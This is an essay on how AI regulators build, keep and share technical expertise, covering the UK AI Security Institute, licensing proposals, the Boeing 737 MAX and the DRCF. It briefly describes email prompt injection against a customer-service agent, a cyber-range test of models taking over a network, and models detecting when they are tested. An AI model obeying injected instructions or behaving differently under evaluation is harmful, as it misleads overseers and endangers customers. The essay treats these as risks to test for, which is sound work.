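An electricity company might want to use an AI agent that reads customers' emails and changes their accounts. To oversee the agent, a regulator needs people who understand how models work, how to test them, how electricity companies use them, and how to turn findings into rules.

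Someone who understands models can predict what might go wrong. For example, an AI agent that reads a company's customer emails receives each email and the company's instructions as one stretch of text, so a fraudster may be able to write an email that the agent treats as an instruction from the company.

To find out how often this happens, a tester could give a copy of the agent a fake inbox, send it thousands of malicious emails and count how many succeed. She also has to know how much a good result proves. If none of n emails succeeds, she can be 95% confident that the true success rate is below about 3/n. To show that fewer than one email in 10,000 would succeed, she needs about 30,000 attempts without a success. Even then, the result holds only for emails like the ones she wrote, and fraudsters will write different kinds.

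Someone who knows the electricity business can judge which failures matter. A bill sent to the wrong address is a nuisance, but cutting off a customer who depends on a ventilator at home could kill them. An electricity regulator would think of that danger immediately, while a machine-learning researcher might not.

Somebody then has to write a rule that the company can follow and a court can enforce, such as "No agent may disconnect a supply until a named employee has approved it" rather than "The agent must be safe". An inspector could check the company's records for the approvals.

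| Expertise | How a regulator acquires it | How it loses it |
|---|---|---|
| How models work | Hires researchers and gets access to new models | Researchers leave, and what they knew goes out of date |
| How to test models | Builds tests and runs them on many models | Models outgrow the tests, or developers withdraw access |
| How a field uses models | Borrows staff from that field and visits deployers | Central staff lose touch with the field |
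| How to write enforceable rules | Drafts rules and defends them in court | Lawyers leave without recording why a rule worked or failed |

### Staff, budgets and pay

The UK has gone furthest in hiring testers into government. Its AI Security Institute has more than 100 technical staff and £66m a year, according to the institute's *About* page. Its leaders have included people from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency. In October 2026 the government promised the institute an additional £120m (HM Treasury, *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI*, 2026).

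The EU AI Office had more than 125 staff in 2025. Most worked on policy, law and support for industry, while 36 worked in the unit that evaluates models. The office reportedly began with €46.5m from existing budgets.

Australia is starting with much less. If the A$29.9m for its AI Safety Institute covers four years, the usual period in an Australian budget, the institute will have about A$7.5m a year, or less than £4m. Assuming each specialist costs A$300,000 a year, that would pay for about 25 people and leave nothing for computing. A team of that size could repeat other countries' tests and examine how models behave in Australian settings, but it could not test every frontier model from scratch.

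Pay is a harder problem than headcount. In July 2026, the AI Security Institute's job advertisement *Frontier Research Engineer, Security* offered most recruits between £65,000 and £145,000. The top figure combines a base salary of £74,605 with a technical allowance of £70,395, outside the government's standard pay framework for digital staff. The EU AI Office's first recruits in 2024 had basic pay starting at roughly €4,000 a month, before allowances.

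In December 2025, OpenAI advertised for a head of preparedness to lead its work on severe risks, at $555,000 a year plus shares. The salary alone, about £415,000, is nearly three times the institute's maximum. The gap is smaller for an ordinary engineer, since this was a very senior post, but no government can offer shares in a fast-growing company.

The institute competes for staff by offering what companies cannot or will not: access to unreleased models from several rival developers, direct influence on government, and freedom to publish. If developers stopped providing their models, the institute would also find it harder to recruit.

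Senior people still leave. By November 2026, the AI Security Institute's *Careers* page described Geoffrey Irving as its former chief scientist and Yarin Gal as a former research director. Others move from government to AI companies. In the House of Commons' *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026), the chair of the Commons science committee objected that Matt Clifford, a former AI adviser to the Prime Minister, had taken a lobbying role at Anthropic while still chairing a public research funder.

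Some turnover is useful because new staff bring recent knowledge from the laboratories, but it also leaves fewer experienced people on the team. If people stay for two years on average and a newcomer needs six months to become useful, a quarter of the staff are learning the job at any time. An average stay of four years reduces that to an eighth, which gives a team of 100 about 12 more experienced people.

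### Secondments and outside advice

A regulator that cannot afford to hire an expert may be able to borrow one through a secondment, in which an employee works elsewhere for a fixed period and then returns. In *Bridging the Expertise Gap*, a policy brief from the Canadian AI institute Mila, von Knebel writes that Singapore sends civil servants to private companies and brings company staff into government, and that Canada plans to place 50 leaders from technology, finance, science and other fields in its public service.

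Secondments are a good way to bring in people who know how a field uses AI. A hospital pharmacist who spends a year at the AI regulator can explain which alerts nurses ignore, and has no stake in a frontier model. An engineer seconded from a frontier developer would know far more about models but could not sensibly assess her own employer's, and there may be only a few other developers whose models she could assess. The regulator also loses her knowledge when she leaves. Von Knebel warns that borrowing experts without building skill inside the regulator can make it more dependent on industry over time.

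Expert panels are cheap and quick to set up, and can warn a regulator about something it has missed. But their advice can depend on who sits on them. The EU's expert group on AI ethics had 52 members, of whom four were ethicists, and von Knebel recounts that the group removed proposed "red lines" on autonomous weapons and the surveillance of citizens from its guidelines. A panel that meets four times a year also cannot check a developer's test results the week before a release.

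That check matters because a company can overwhelm a regulator with material or hand over only the favourable part, which von Knebel calls information capture. Advisers can suggest what to ask for, but the regulator needs staff who can rerun the test to find out whether the answer is true.

### Models and computing power

Testers learn mostly by testing, so they need models to test and computers to run them on. The UK institute has priority access to more than £1.5bn of public computing resources. The Australian government was still working out how much computing power the country had when its Department of Industry, Science and Resources published the *National AI Plan* (2025).

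Developers sometimes offer to fill such a gap. A new British laboratory for AI and biosecurity will receive £100m from the government and up to £200m in credits from OpenAI and Anthropic for using their models. The credits probably cost the companies much less than £200m, since the figure presumably reflects the price to customers. The laboratory isn't a regulator, so this may be a good deal, but a testing body in the same position would depend on two of the companies it tested for most of its resources.

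### Supervising the same company for years

Some knowledge comes only from watching one company for a long time. In 2014 the US Federal Reserve assigned 15 to 20 staff to each of the eight largest American bank groups. These staff read the banks' internal reports, some daily, and regularly met their managers. After a few years, a supervisor knows whom to ask about a problem and can tell when a familiar report has changed for no obvious reason.

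Ball and Ramakrishnan counted five to ten frontier developers in the United States. Supervising each one with a team as large as those the Federal Reserve uses would take 75 to 200 people in total. That could occupy the UK institute's entire technical staff and leave nobody to build new tests. Moving supervisors to another company about every five years makes capture less likely, but the regulator loses some of the knowledge they were there to gain.

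### The UK institute's test of December 2026

On 1 December 2026, the AI Security Institute published *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range to date*. A cyber range is a simulated computer network on which people or AI models can practise attacks without harming anyone. Zero Energy imitated the network of a well-protected company, and its designers had not deliberately added a way in.

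The institute measured whether each model could take over the network without human help. Both OpenAI models did so in every run they completed, and both carried out original security research in the process. The median cost for GPT-6.2 Astra was $168. An earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, never succeeded. No model had beaten the institute's smaller, weakly defended network until April.

Few governments could have produced this result. The institute had to design a network hard enough to reveal differences between the models, and run the models with their safeguards off, presumably with OpenAI's help. Once the network existed, each attempt took few resources. Most of the expertise went into building the test, so the institute now needs a harder one.

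The test does not measure how much damage the models would do in the real world. Nobody was defending the simulated network, whereas a large company has staff who watch for intruders. The institute turned the safeguards off to find out what the models could do, so the result does not show how often a criminal could get the same help from the public version. The test also does not compare the danger with the benefit to companies that use the same skill to find their own weaknesses.

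A mistake in the setup also gave the models more access at the start than the institute had intended, and the institute rightly disclosed this. But evidence that persuades researchers may not be enough for a court. If a regulator had used the result to ban GPT-6.2 Astra, OpenAI's lawyers would have challenged that mistake first, and the regulator would have had to repeat the test.

The institute concluded that the result supported OpenAI's rating of both models as "Critical" for cyber risk. OpenAI wrote that scale, and no British law requires any action when a model reaches its highest level. The report appeared about two weeks after GPT-6.2 Astra went on sale.

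### Whether a safety institute should have legal powers

ControlAI, a campaign group concerned about human extinction, wants to make the AI Security Institute a regulator. ControlAI's *A New Regulator for Advanced AI Systems* proposes three licences. Developers would need a licence to train a model with more than 10²⁵ operations, and data centres would need one if they could perform more than 10¹⁷ operations a second. Companies that build applications on a licensed model would also need one, but approval would be automatic unless they significantly increased the model's abilities. A board could order any model shut down.

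The threshold for data centres, 10¹⁷ operations a second, looks far too low. A data centre running at that speed would take more than three years to train a model that needed a licence. About a hundred of Nvidia's H100 chips, which date from 2022, can reach it. Universities and small cloud companies would need licences, and the institute's testers would spend their time on places that could not train a frontier model.

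ControlAI would also ban systems that "surpass human intelligence in general tasks". Before the institute could enforce this, somebody would have to decide which tasks to test, which humans to compare the systems with, and what score would count as surpassing them. The institute has many people who could design such a test, but it has never had to write a rule and defend it in court.

There are two reasons to give the institute powers, whatever these details turn out to be. First, a separate regulator would need the same scarce testers and would probably recruit many of them from the institute. Second, powers would make the institute's access secure. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee pointed out that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee that companies will disclose incidents, or that anyone will act when the institute and a company disagree about whether a model is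 safe. The Joint Committee on Human Rights listed the institute's lack of statutory power among the weaknesses of existing protection.

The main objection is that companies tell less to a body that can punish them. The institute says it has "privileged access to their development approaches" and helps developers with decisions about safety. An engineer can now tell the institute that a safeguard keeps failing, and get help. If the institute could fine her employer, a lawyer would want to review her message first. Nobody has measured how much information would be lost. Companies may also cooperate now partly because they fear a law if they don't. The loss would probably be small for models and test results, because a law could compel companies to hand them over, but larger for informal conversations, which can't be compelled.

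The institute helps developers improve their safeguards. If it also licensed their models, it would be judging safeguards it had helped design, and might be slow to find fault with them.

American aviation law separates the right to information from the power to punish. The National Transportation Safety Board investigates crashes and can compel testimony and documents, but the power to fine airlines and ground aircraft belongs to the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). The law also bars the use of the board's reports in lawsuits for damages, so that companies have less reason to hide things from investigators.

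The UK could similarly give the institute a right to test models and demand documents, and leave licences and fines to a regulator. The law would have to specify what information the institute passes to the regulator. If it passed on everything, companies would treat the two bodies as one. Under a reasonable rule, the institute would share test results and evidence of imminent danger but keep ordinary technical discussions confidential.

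This arrangement also fits the Joint Committee's plan better than conversion would. The committee wants an independent body that deals with discrimination and privacy as well as catastrophic risks, but the institute is part of a ministry and does not work on bias. Either change would probably need a new act. According to *AI safety*, a House of Commons Library briefing (Rough, 2026), the Crime and Policing Act 2026 gave ministers some power to regulate AI safety, but that power mainly concerns illegal AI-generated content, and they had not used it by mid-October.

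### Boeing and the 737 MAX

A regulator can also manage with fewer experts by letting the company do the checks. The FAA has done this for decades, because it could never employ enough engineers to examine every part of every aircraft. The FAA used to appoint the manufacturers' employees who carried out checks on its behalf, and they reported to the agency. Under a system that Boeing joined in 2009, the company chose and managed these employees itself. About 1,500 Boeing employees did this work, and an FAA office of about 45 people oversaw them.

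Boeing's 737 MAX had new software, called MCAS, that pushed the nose down when a sensor indicated it was too high. In the original design, the software could move part of the tail by 0.6 degrees at a time. In 2016 Boeing raised this to 2.5 degrees and made the software work at low speeds too. It relied on a single sensor. Key FAA engineers did not know about the change, and the safety assessment they had received described the weaker version. Faulty sensor readings triggered the software on two flights, in Indonesia in October 2018 and Ethiopia in March 2019, and the crashes killed 346 people.

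The FAA at first kept most of the checking of the Boeing 737 MAX for itself, delegating 28 of 87 certification plans to Boeing, but by November 2016 it had delegated 79 of 91, according to the US transport department's inspector general. To decide which plans to keep, the FAA had to know which parts of the aircraft were new or risky, and it depended on Boeing to tell it. The FAA had too few people who understood the whole system well enough to notice that one part needed another look. Delegation alone does not explain the aircraft's crashes, because it had coexisted with a very good safety record for many years.

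More staff might not have been enough. Boeing admitted in 2021 that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA about the software. After the first crash, the FAA's analysts estimated that without a correction there could be about 15 more fatal crashes over the life of the fleet. The agency had the expertise in this case but still made a poor decision. It warned pilots but let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on new software.

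Von Knebel also blames the FAA's growing dependence on fees from manufacturers. That is doubtful, because the agency gets most of its money from taxes on air travel and fuel and from the general budget.

In 2020, Congress required the FAA to approve the individual employees who act for it, and required manufacturers to disclose important safety information about systems like MCAS. An AI regulator that relied on developers' tests would need similar rules, above all a duty to report any change made to a model after testing. It would also need enough staff to repeat some of the tests.

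A regulator would not have to repeat all of a developer's tests. Suppose a developer submits 100 test results, of which five are false. If the regulator repeats ten tests chosen at random, it has a 42% chance of catching at least one false result. If it repeats 30, the chance is 84%. This works only if the developer cannot predict which tests the regulator will choose. Repeating tests also would not reveal dangers that none of the tests covered.

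### Licensed private regulators

Governments could instead get the expertise from private companies. *Regulatory Markets* (Hadfield and Clark, 2026) proposes that governments license private companies to act as regulators and require AI companies to hire one. Gillian Hadfield is a legal scholar, and Jack Clark works for Anthropic, which such regulators would oversee. They first published the idea in 2019.

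The government would choose the result it wanted, such as a maximum rate of fraudulent payments or no unjustified discrimination in hiring. A private regulator would have to show that its methods achieved that result before it received a licence, and the government would audit it afterwards. A bank that used AI to approve payments would choose a licensed regulator, which might automatically sample the bank's transactions every day. Private regulators would compete to find cheaper and better methods, and could work in many countries.

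Hadfield and Clark argue that governments lack the technical skill to write detailed rules for AI, but that leaving the details to industry standards bodies lets private companies make choices that belong to voters. To solve both problems, they propose that elected governments decide how much discrimination or fraud is acceptable and private regulators work out how to meet those limits. They accept that the approach will not suit every case.

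Relying on private regulators suits harms that happen often. A government can count fraudulent payments at a thousand banks and see within months which private regulator does best. Rare disasters give it much less evidence. Suppose, with invented numbers, that developers under a good private regulator have a 1% chance of a disaster each year, and those under a bad one have a 5% chance. The good regulator then has a 95% chance of five years without a disaster, and the bad one has a 77% chance. If the government began with no idea which was which, five years without a disaster would raise its confidence that a regulator was good from 50% to only 55%. To tell them apart sooner, it would have to examine their methods, which requires the technical skill it wanted them to supply.

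Competition between regulators can also weaken oversight, because an AI company would like a regulator that is cheap and lenient. Some American lenders wanted the same before 2008, when they could choose their supervisor. Hadfield and Clark rely on government audits to prevent this. Licences can also suppress the competition their plan needs. Von Knebel gives the example of American credit-rating agencies, whose official designation kept rivals out and helped create an oligopoly.

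Europe has long used private assessors for medical devices, but they can miss serious fraud. TÜV Rheinland, a German company, certified the quality system of PIP, a French manufacturer that was secretly filling breast implants with industrial silicone. Hundreds of thousands of women had received PIP's implants by the time French inspectors exposed the fraud in 2010. TÜV Rheinland had announced its visits in advance and checked PIP's procedures without testing the implants. The EU's AI Act gives similar assessors a role in certifying some biometric systems.

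SB 813, a 2025 California bill, adopted part of Hadfield and Clark's idea. The state would have approved private organisations to certify AI developers, and an early version gave certified developers a defence in some lawsuits over harm. The bill did not pass that year. Certification would have been voluntary, so a careless developer could have ignored it. A developer that wanted only the legal protection would have had a reason to look for the least demanding certifier.

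## Sharing expertise with sector regulators

Shared expertise means staff, tests, data and guidance that one body makes available to other regulators. Few sector regulators can afford their own staff to test advanced models. Lord Holmes argues that several regulators who know their own fields but not AI "in reality look like no competent regulator at all". That is too harsh on Ofcom, which has many AI specialists, but it is true of many smaller bodies.

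### Seven means of sharing

Suppose a health regulator hears that software for sorting hospital referral letters has started to rank urgent patients too low. It employs doctors and inspectors, but nobody who can examine the general-purpose model inside the software. The AI regulator has testers who can examine the model but would not recognise an urgent referral.

The AI regulator could second a tester to the health regulator for six months. The tester would learn from the doctors what an urgent letter looks like and teach the inspectors which records to ask for. However, a secondment helps only one sector at a time.

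A common testing laboratory can serve every sector. The doctors would choose, say, 5,000 old letters and agree on the right ranking for each, and the laboratory would run them through the software's latest version and the one before it. It could then adapt the same equipment to test a bank's software for much less money. Regulators can also share some tools without sharing testers. In 2024, the AI Security Institute released its testing software, Inspect, for anyone to use for free. Regulators have built tools too. According to SCL's *DRCF shares insights about innovating with generative AI*, the Competition and Markets Authority has a model that scans websites for drip pricing, in which sellers reveal compulsory charges only during the purchase.

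Joint guidance sets out in one text what two regulators both expect, so that a hospital does not get conflicting instructions. The text is much less useful if the regulators do not endorse it. For example, *What the UK Told Us About AI Adoption and Digital Regulation*, published by the DRCF, the forum of four British digital regulators, states that its findings do not represent its members' views or policies.

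An incident database can connect reports from a hospital and a bank only if it records which model each product uses. The hospital may know only the product's name, so the software firm has to disclose the model and version.

Secrecy laws prevent many regulators from sharing confidential data without legal permission. An official at the UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) who discloses confidential information about a firm without legal authority can go to prison for up to two years. The law provides exceptions, known as gateways, which specify who may receive information and for what purpose. If a gateway names its recipients, a new AI regulator could not rely on it until a change in the law added the regulator to the list.

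In a joint investigation, regulators collect evidence together and then each decide the case under their own law. In 2018, a failed move to a new computer system left many customers of the bank TSB unable to use their accounts. The FCA and the Prudential Regulation Authority, which supervises the financial soundness of banks, investigated together. In 2022 they fined TSB £29.75m and £18.9m respectively.

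A duty to consult obliges one regulator to ask another for advice before it acts. The Online Safety Act, for instance, requires Ofcom to consult the Information Commissioner when it prepares its codes of practice, but Ofcom does not have to take the advice. A law can strengthen the duty by requiring a regulator to give written reasons whenever it rejects advice.

Much of this sharing needs only an agreement, which British regulators usually call a memorandum of understanding. The parts that involve compulsion or secrecy need a statute.

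| Means | What an agreement can do | What needs a statute |
|---|---|---|
| Secondment | Lend staff and settle who pays | Letting the borrowed person use powers that the law reserves for the host's own officials |
| Testing laboratory | Test products that companies offer or anyone can buy | Making a company hand over its product or model |
| Joint guidance | Publish a common reading of existing law | Making courts take the guidance into account |
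| Incident database | Collect voluntary reports | Making companies report, and protecting those who do |
| Confidential data | Settle how to request and store data | Allowing disclosures that secrecy law forbids |
| Joint investigation | Divide up the work | Giving a regulator powers it lacks |
| Duty to consult | Promise to consult | Letting a court overturn a decision made without consultation |

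The EU's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, lets some regulators request tests of high-risk AI systems. If a company's documents are not enough to establish whether a system broke the law on fundamental rights, an equality body can ask the authority that supervises the system to organise testing. An equality body could therefore obtain evidence for its case even if it had no technical staff.

### The Turing study of 2022

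In 2022 the Alan Turing Institute, the UK's national institute for data science and AI, examined whether British regulators needed to share expertise. Its report, *Common Regulatory Capacity for AI*, covers both the regulation of AI and regulators' own use of it. The government's Office for AI commissioned the study, and a working group of regulators advised the researchers.

According to the Australian law firm Gilbert + Tobin, no complete list of British regulators existed, so the researchers had to compile one first. The list ranged from the Bank of England to the Farriers Registration Council, which regulates people who shoe horses. They then interviewed staff at large, medium and small regulators, and tried out a questionnaire on how ready each body was for AI.

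Regulators of every size reported serious gaps in knowledge, skills, money and coordination with each other. The most common complaint was that their organisations could not absorb and use new knowledge about AI, which staff largely blamed on weak senior leadership. Regulators also had no shared vocabulary. One interviewee said that "people are talking about the same thing but in different ways".

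The interviewees wanted a map of how companies use AI in each sector and where regulation has gaps. They also wanted joint training and access to a common pool of experts. Existing forums helped, but they met only some of the needs, covered only some of the regulators, and lacked secure funding.

The study proposed an AI and Regulation Common Capacity Hub, which would map risks, build tools, train staff and help regulators share staff. Regulators would join voluntarily, and the hub would have no power over them or companies. The interviewees unanimously opposed a single AI regulator for the whole economy. They also opposed a coordinating unit inside government, because it might threaten their independence.

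Their unanimity is weak evidence against a single regulator, since many of them might have lost work to it. Their complaints about their own leaders are more convincing, because they had little to gain by exaggerating. The Alan Turing Institute's recommendation on who should host the hub also deserves some caution, because it called for a politically independent centre of excellence in AI with a national and international research network, which describes the institute itself very well.

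The government did not build the hub, although Thomas and Krook report in *What does the government’s white paper consultation response mean* that its 2023 white paper cited the study. The white paper instead planned a central function within government, much like the unit the interviewees had opposed. In February 2024 ministers announced £10m to improve regulators' skills and tools. Thomas and Krook welcomed the money but thought regulators would need more.

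Gilbert + Tobin's *Will the UK's unique AI regulatory model survive its election* recounts a parliamentary committee's calculation that splitting the funding equally among 14 regulators would give each about 0.0085% of Microsoft's annual UK turnover. The comparison is of limited use because a regulator does not need to match Microsoft's sales. But each share would have been only about £714,000, enough to employ five or six specialists for a year at £130,000 each.

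The hub might also have lacked some of the independence hoped for in the study. In 2025 the technology secretary pressed the Turing Institute to focus on defence and national security and suggested that its funding could depend on reform. Its chief executive stepped down later that year. If thirteen regulators had relied on a hub there, they might have had to find new experts at short notice.

### The Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum

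The UK's closest equivalent to the hub is the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum (DRCF), a voluntary group of four regulators that includes Ofcom and the Information Commissioner's Office. The DRCF's *2024/25 Annual Report* (2025) describes a core team of 16 people, who work with staff from the regulators.

The DRCF does several of the things the Turing study recommended. In 2024/25 it surveyed 750 developers and deployers of generative AI and 4,000 consumers. It seconded graduates from one member to another and ran training sessions with more than 1,000 attendances in total. It also held quarterly meetings with 13 other regulators, including those for medicines, care homes and gambling. The DRCF's *Workplan 2026/27* (2026) adds a review of the measures regulators use to manage AI risks. It also adds a Research Lab, which will coordinate research agendas rather than test models.

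The forum's most ambitious joint project was the AI and Digital Hub, a free advice service that ran for a year from April 2024. It served companies whose products fell under at least two of the four regulators. A company using AI to help financial advisers, for example, needed to know about both financial and data protection law. One regulator led each reply, but every regulator involved had to approve it.

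The results were modest. The DRCF's *Laying the foundations for cross-regulatory innovation support* (2025) reports that 30 companies applied, of which nine received full replies and 11 partial help. The target was to reply within eight weeks, but accepted applicants waited 93 to 169 days. The service cost £1,269,248 in total, including setup, or about £63,000 for each company helped. The DRCF also published eight anonymous case studies that other companies could use.

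Much of the delay arose because the regulators had to agree on each reply. Some were still writing their own policies, and they differed in how much risk they would accept and in who had to approve a reply. For example, if four regulators each independently have an 80% chance of approving a draft the first time, the chance that all four do so is 41% (0.8⁴).

The DRCF hired the Centre for Strategy & Evaluation Services to evaluate the pilot. Companies told the evaluators that the advice had saved them time and money, and one made the UK a priority market after receiving it. Regulators said they had gained confidence in working together. These are the participants' own opinions, and the evaluators did not compare the companies with similar ones that had received no advice. They recommended expanding the pilot modestly and separating simple questions from complex ones.

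Evidence from American conservation law supports that last recommendation. Federal agencies must consult wildlife officials before they approve a project that could affect an endangered species. In 2015, Jacob Malcom and Ya-Wei Li examined 88,290 of these consultations, which spanned about seven years. Officials handled 92% of them informally, in a median of 13 days, while formal consultations took a median of 62 days. A duty to consult therefore need not be slow, as long as officials can handle most cases informally.

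Schlesinger and Kretschmer, in *Researching the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum (DRCF)*, are more positive about the forum as a whole. They concluded from in-depth interviews that it had shown regulators "can cross boundaries and pool their knowledge". The research is useful for understanding how officials cooperate, but it did not measure whether their cooperation made the public any safer. Australia, Canada, the Netherlands and Ireland have adopted similar models, but they may have done so before anyone knew how well the forum worked.

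A voluntary forum can also do little when a member loses interest. The American law professors Jody Freeman and Jim Rossi argued in 2012 that coordination is often better than merging agencies, because a merger removes old boundaries but creates new ones. They also found that courts usually cannot enforce the agreements American agencies sign with each other. They favoured stronger tools, such as compulsory consultation and joint rules, where the stakes justify them.

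Computer Weekly reported that the three regulators at the February 2026 hearing preferred a coordinating body to a single AI regulator. Their evidence to the Joint Committee on Human Rights was more guarded. Breeze said that if such a body existed, Ofcom would want it to delegate matters within Ofcom's expertise. Stephenson wanted the government to begin by giving existing regulators enough money to do their work and cooperate. Ofcom and the Information Commissioner's Office already share a building, but the Equality and Human Rights Commission needs outside expertise more than either and is not a member of the forum.

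### Spain's AI agency and France's data scientists

Spain created a national AI authority, the Agencia Española de Supervisión de la Inteligencia Artificial (AESIA), in 2023, before the EU finished its AI Act. The agency is based in A Coruña and began work in 2024. It belongs to the ministry responsible for digital policy, so it is not fully independent of government.

The Spanish AI agency's most substantial contribution so far is a set of 16 guides to the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems, published in December 2025. They drew on a government sandbox in which the developers of 12 such systems tried to apply the requirements before these became compulsory. The guides cover tasks such as managing risk, keeping records and arranging human oversight. They are written mainly for companies and are not binding, but they also give Spain's central bank, medicines agency and data protection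 authority a common starting point. The EU amended the act seven months after the guides were published, so the agency has to keep them up to date.

Sandboxes also show that a central AI authority needs other regulators' knowledge. *Operationalising AI Regulatory Sandboxes under the EU AI Act* (2025) notes that joining one does not limit the powers of regulators for data protection, equality, consumer protection or competition. A company could follow the AI authority's advice and still face action from any of them. To give reliable advice, the authority has to involve these regulators from the start, and the paper warns that such coordination has been difficult in financial sandboxes.

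France chose a model closer to the Turing proposal. Its Pôle d'expertise de la régulation numérique (PEReN), founded in 2020, is a team of data scientists who work for other public bodies. A regulator that suspects a platform's algorithm treats some sellers unfairly can ask PEReN to collect and analyse the data. PEReN does not issue fines, and the regulator keeps the case. Gilbert + Tobin note that the Turing study cited PEReN as an example. PEReN's design is probably the easiest to copy, because it needs few people and takes no work away from existing regulators.

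### What pooling saves

An example with invented numbers shows how sharing expertise can save money. Suppose 13 regulators each need £5m of AI expertise a year, or £65m in total, and 60% of what they need is the same for all of them, such as tests of widely used general-purpose models. One central body could do that shared work once for £3m. The regulators would still spend £2m each on work specific to their fields, or £26m together. Meetings, liaison staff and adapting results would cost another £0.8m per regulator, or £10.4m. The new total would be £39.4m, a saving of £25.6m a year.

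The general formula uses four quantities:

- n is the number of regulators.
- F is what each would spend if it worked alone.
- s is the share of that spending that goes on needs common to all of them.
- c is the cost of serving one regulator from the centre.

Without pooling, the total is n·F. With pooling, it is s·F for the common work, n·(1 − s)·F for the specific work and n·c for the service. The saving is therefore:

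n·F − [s·F + n·(1 − s)·F + n·c] = (n − 1)·s·F − n·c

Pooling saves every regulator except the first from paying for the common work, but each regulator, including the first, adds to the cost of the service. Pooling breaks even when the common share of the need, s, equals n·c ÷ [(n − 1)·F]. In the example this is 10.4 ÷ 60, or about 17%, and pooling loses money below that share. The table shows the annual saving in millions of pounds for other values.

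| Share of need that is common | Service costs £0.8m per regulator | Service costs £2m per regulator |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | −4.4 | −20.0 |
| 30% | 7.6 | −8.0 |
| 60% | 25.6 | 10.0 |
| 80% | 37.6 | 22.0 |

Adding members has a limited benefit, lowering the break-even share from about 21% with four regulators to 16% with a very large number. The cost of service matters more and is easy to underestimate. In 2012, the National Audit Office, which audits British government spending, examined five centres that handled payroll, accounts and similar work for several public bodies. They had cost £1.4bn instead of the expected £0.9bn, partly because they had tailored their services too closely to each customer. AI testing varies much more between medicines and mortgages than payroll does between departments.

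The DRCF believes that its joint AI research probably saved each of its four members £200,000, or £800,000 in total. If all the research was useful to all four and coordination cost nothing, the formula implies that each would otherwise have spent about £267,000. But some members might not have commissioned the research on their own, in which case they gained knowledge but saved no money. Coordination also costs money. If each of the 16 people in the core team costs £80,000 a year, the team costs £1.28m a year, although it does much more than AI research.

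The example also assumes that every regulator could afford £5m, which would be 29% of the Equality and Human Rights Commission's £17.1m budget. If only four of the thirteen would spend £5m and the rest nothing, the pooled system would cost £19.4m more than their combined £20m, but nine regulators would gain expertise they would otherwise lack. For small regulators, this access to expertise is a better argument for pooling than savings, and a government that expects only savings may underfund the centre.

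### A medical device and a credit model

How much expertise regulators need in common depends on which test results apply in more than one field. For example, one firm might build software that sorts hospital referral letters, while another uses the same general-purpose model to predict from applicants' letters and bank statements whether they will repay a loan. Such overlaps are likely, because a few companies supply many of the models in use. In a joint survey of British financial firms in 2024, the Bank of England and the FCA found that three providers accounted for 44% of the outside model providers that firms named.

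A central laboratory tests the model and reports three findings.

| Finding about the model | Referral software | Credit tool |
|---|---|---|
| It sometimes obeys instructions hidden in a document | Smaller risk, because doctors write the letters | Serious risk, because applicants supply the documents and want a good score |
| It misreads some letters in imperfect English | Matters if letters quote patients' own words | Matters, and may lead to unlawful discrimination |
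| Its developer changed it in March | Repeat the safety tests | Repeat the accuracy and fairness tests |

All three findings are useful to both regulators, but the laboratory cannot tell either regulator how serious a fault is in that regulator's field. Either firm may also have trained the model further, which could have removed a fault or made it worse. Each regulator should therefore treat the findings as a reason to test the finished product.

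Error rates transfer least well between sectors. Suppose both tools flag 90% of the cases they should and wrongly flag 5% of the others. If 1% of 10,000 referral letters are urgent, the software finds 90 of the 100 urgent patients and wrongly marks 495 others as urgent. If 10% of 10,000 loan applicants would fail to repay, the credit tool identifies 900 of these 1,000 and wrongly rejects 450 people who would have repaid.

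The health regulator might accept 495 unnecessary early appointments but not ten missed patients, one of whom could die. The financial regulator would worry more about the 450 wrongly rejected applicants, especially if most of them belonged to one ethnic group. The same percentages could therefore be acceptable in one field and unacceptable in the other, and central testing cannot determine where they are acceptable. The laws also differ. A medical device needs clinical evidence, while a lender must meet rules on affordable lending and the fair treatment of customers.

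Findings can also pass from a sector to the centre. Doctors checking the referral software might notice that it overlooks the word "no" in phrases such as "no history of cancer". The laboratory could then test whether the model makes the same mistake with "no missed payments" and, if it does, warn the financial regulator before anyone complains. This works only if the doctors' report names the model and somebody at the laboratory has time to read it.

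A government could use this kind of exercise to estimate s before it sets up a central body. If testing the model costs £300,000 and each product needs another £200,000 of its own tests, the common share is 60%. The share would be much lower if the two firms used different models, because the laboratory would have to test both.

### When the shared test is wrong

If 13 regulators rely on one laboratory, a mistake there affects all of them. Suppose a regulator working alone has a 20% chance of missing a fault, while a better-equipped laboratory has a 5% chance. On average, 2.6 of the 13 regulators would miss the fault if they worked alone, against 0.65 if they shared the laboratory. But with the shared laboratory, all 13 would miss it 5% of the time, which would almost never happen if they tested separately and their errors were independent.

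From 2008, Volkswagen sold diesel cars with software that detected official laboratory tests and reduced emissions only during them. An approval in one EU country was valid in all the others, so the same deception worked across Europe. About 11 million cars worldwide had the software. Researchers at West Virginia University helped to expose the deception by measuring emissions on the road, and Volkswagen admitted it in September 2015. AI raises a similar danger because some models can detect when they are being tested.

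The researchers caught Volkswagen because they used a different method; more regulators repeating the same laboratory test would not have. A central AI laboratory should therefore publish its methods where it safely can, and pay a few outside teams to look for the same faults in other ways. If the laboratory had a 5% chance of missing a fault, and two outside teams each had an independent 20% chance, the chance that all three missed it would be 0.2%. The real improvement would be smaller, because testers read the same research and tend to miss the same faults.

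### Keeping sector regulators capable

A sector regulator that can send every AI question to the centre may stop learning about AI. In a 1990 study of companies, Wesley Cohen and Daniel Levinthal argued that a firm needs to do some research of its own to recognise and use what others discover. They called this ability "absorptive capacity", and the Turing researchers used the same term for what British regulators most often lacked. A health regulator with no AI staff might not know what to ask the laboratory, or might take a good average score as proof that a product was safe.

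Sector regulators therefore still need their own funding when expertise is pooled. In the worked example, every regulator keeps £2m for its own work. If ministers halved that because a central body existed, they would save another £13m, but the checks that only a medicines or banking specialist can do would suffer. The laboratory can help by running tests with sector staff, so that they learn the method as well as the result.

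A central body can also take specialists that sector regulators need. Suppose 13 regulators have four AI specialists each, and the central body hires 26 people, half of them from the regulators. If it takes one from each, every regulator loses a quarter of its specialists. A regulator with only one could be left with none. The central body could reduce the damage by borrowing people for a fixed period with a right to return, and by training new recruits who later move to sector regulators. The DRCF's graduate scheme already does some of this on a small scale.

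### Secrecy law

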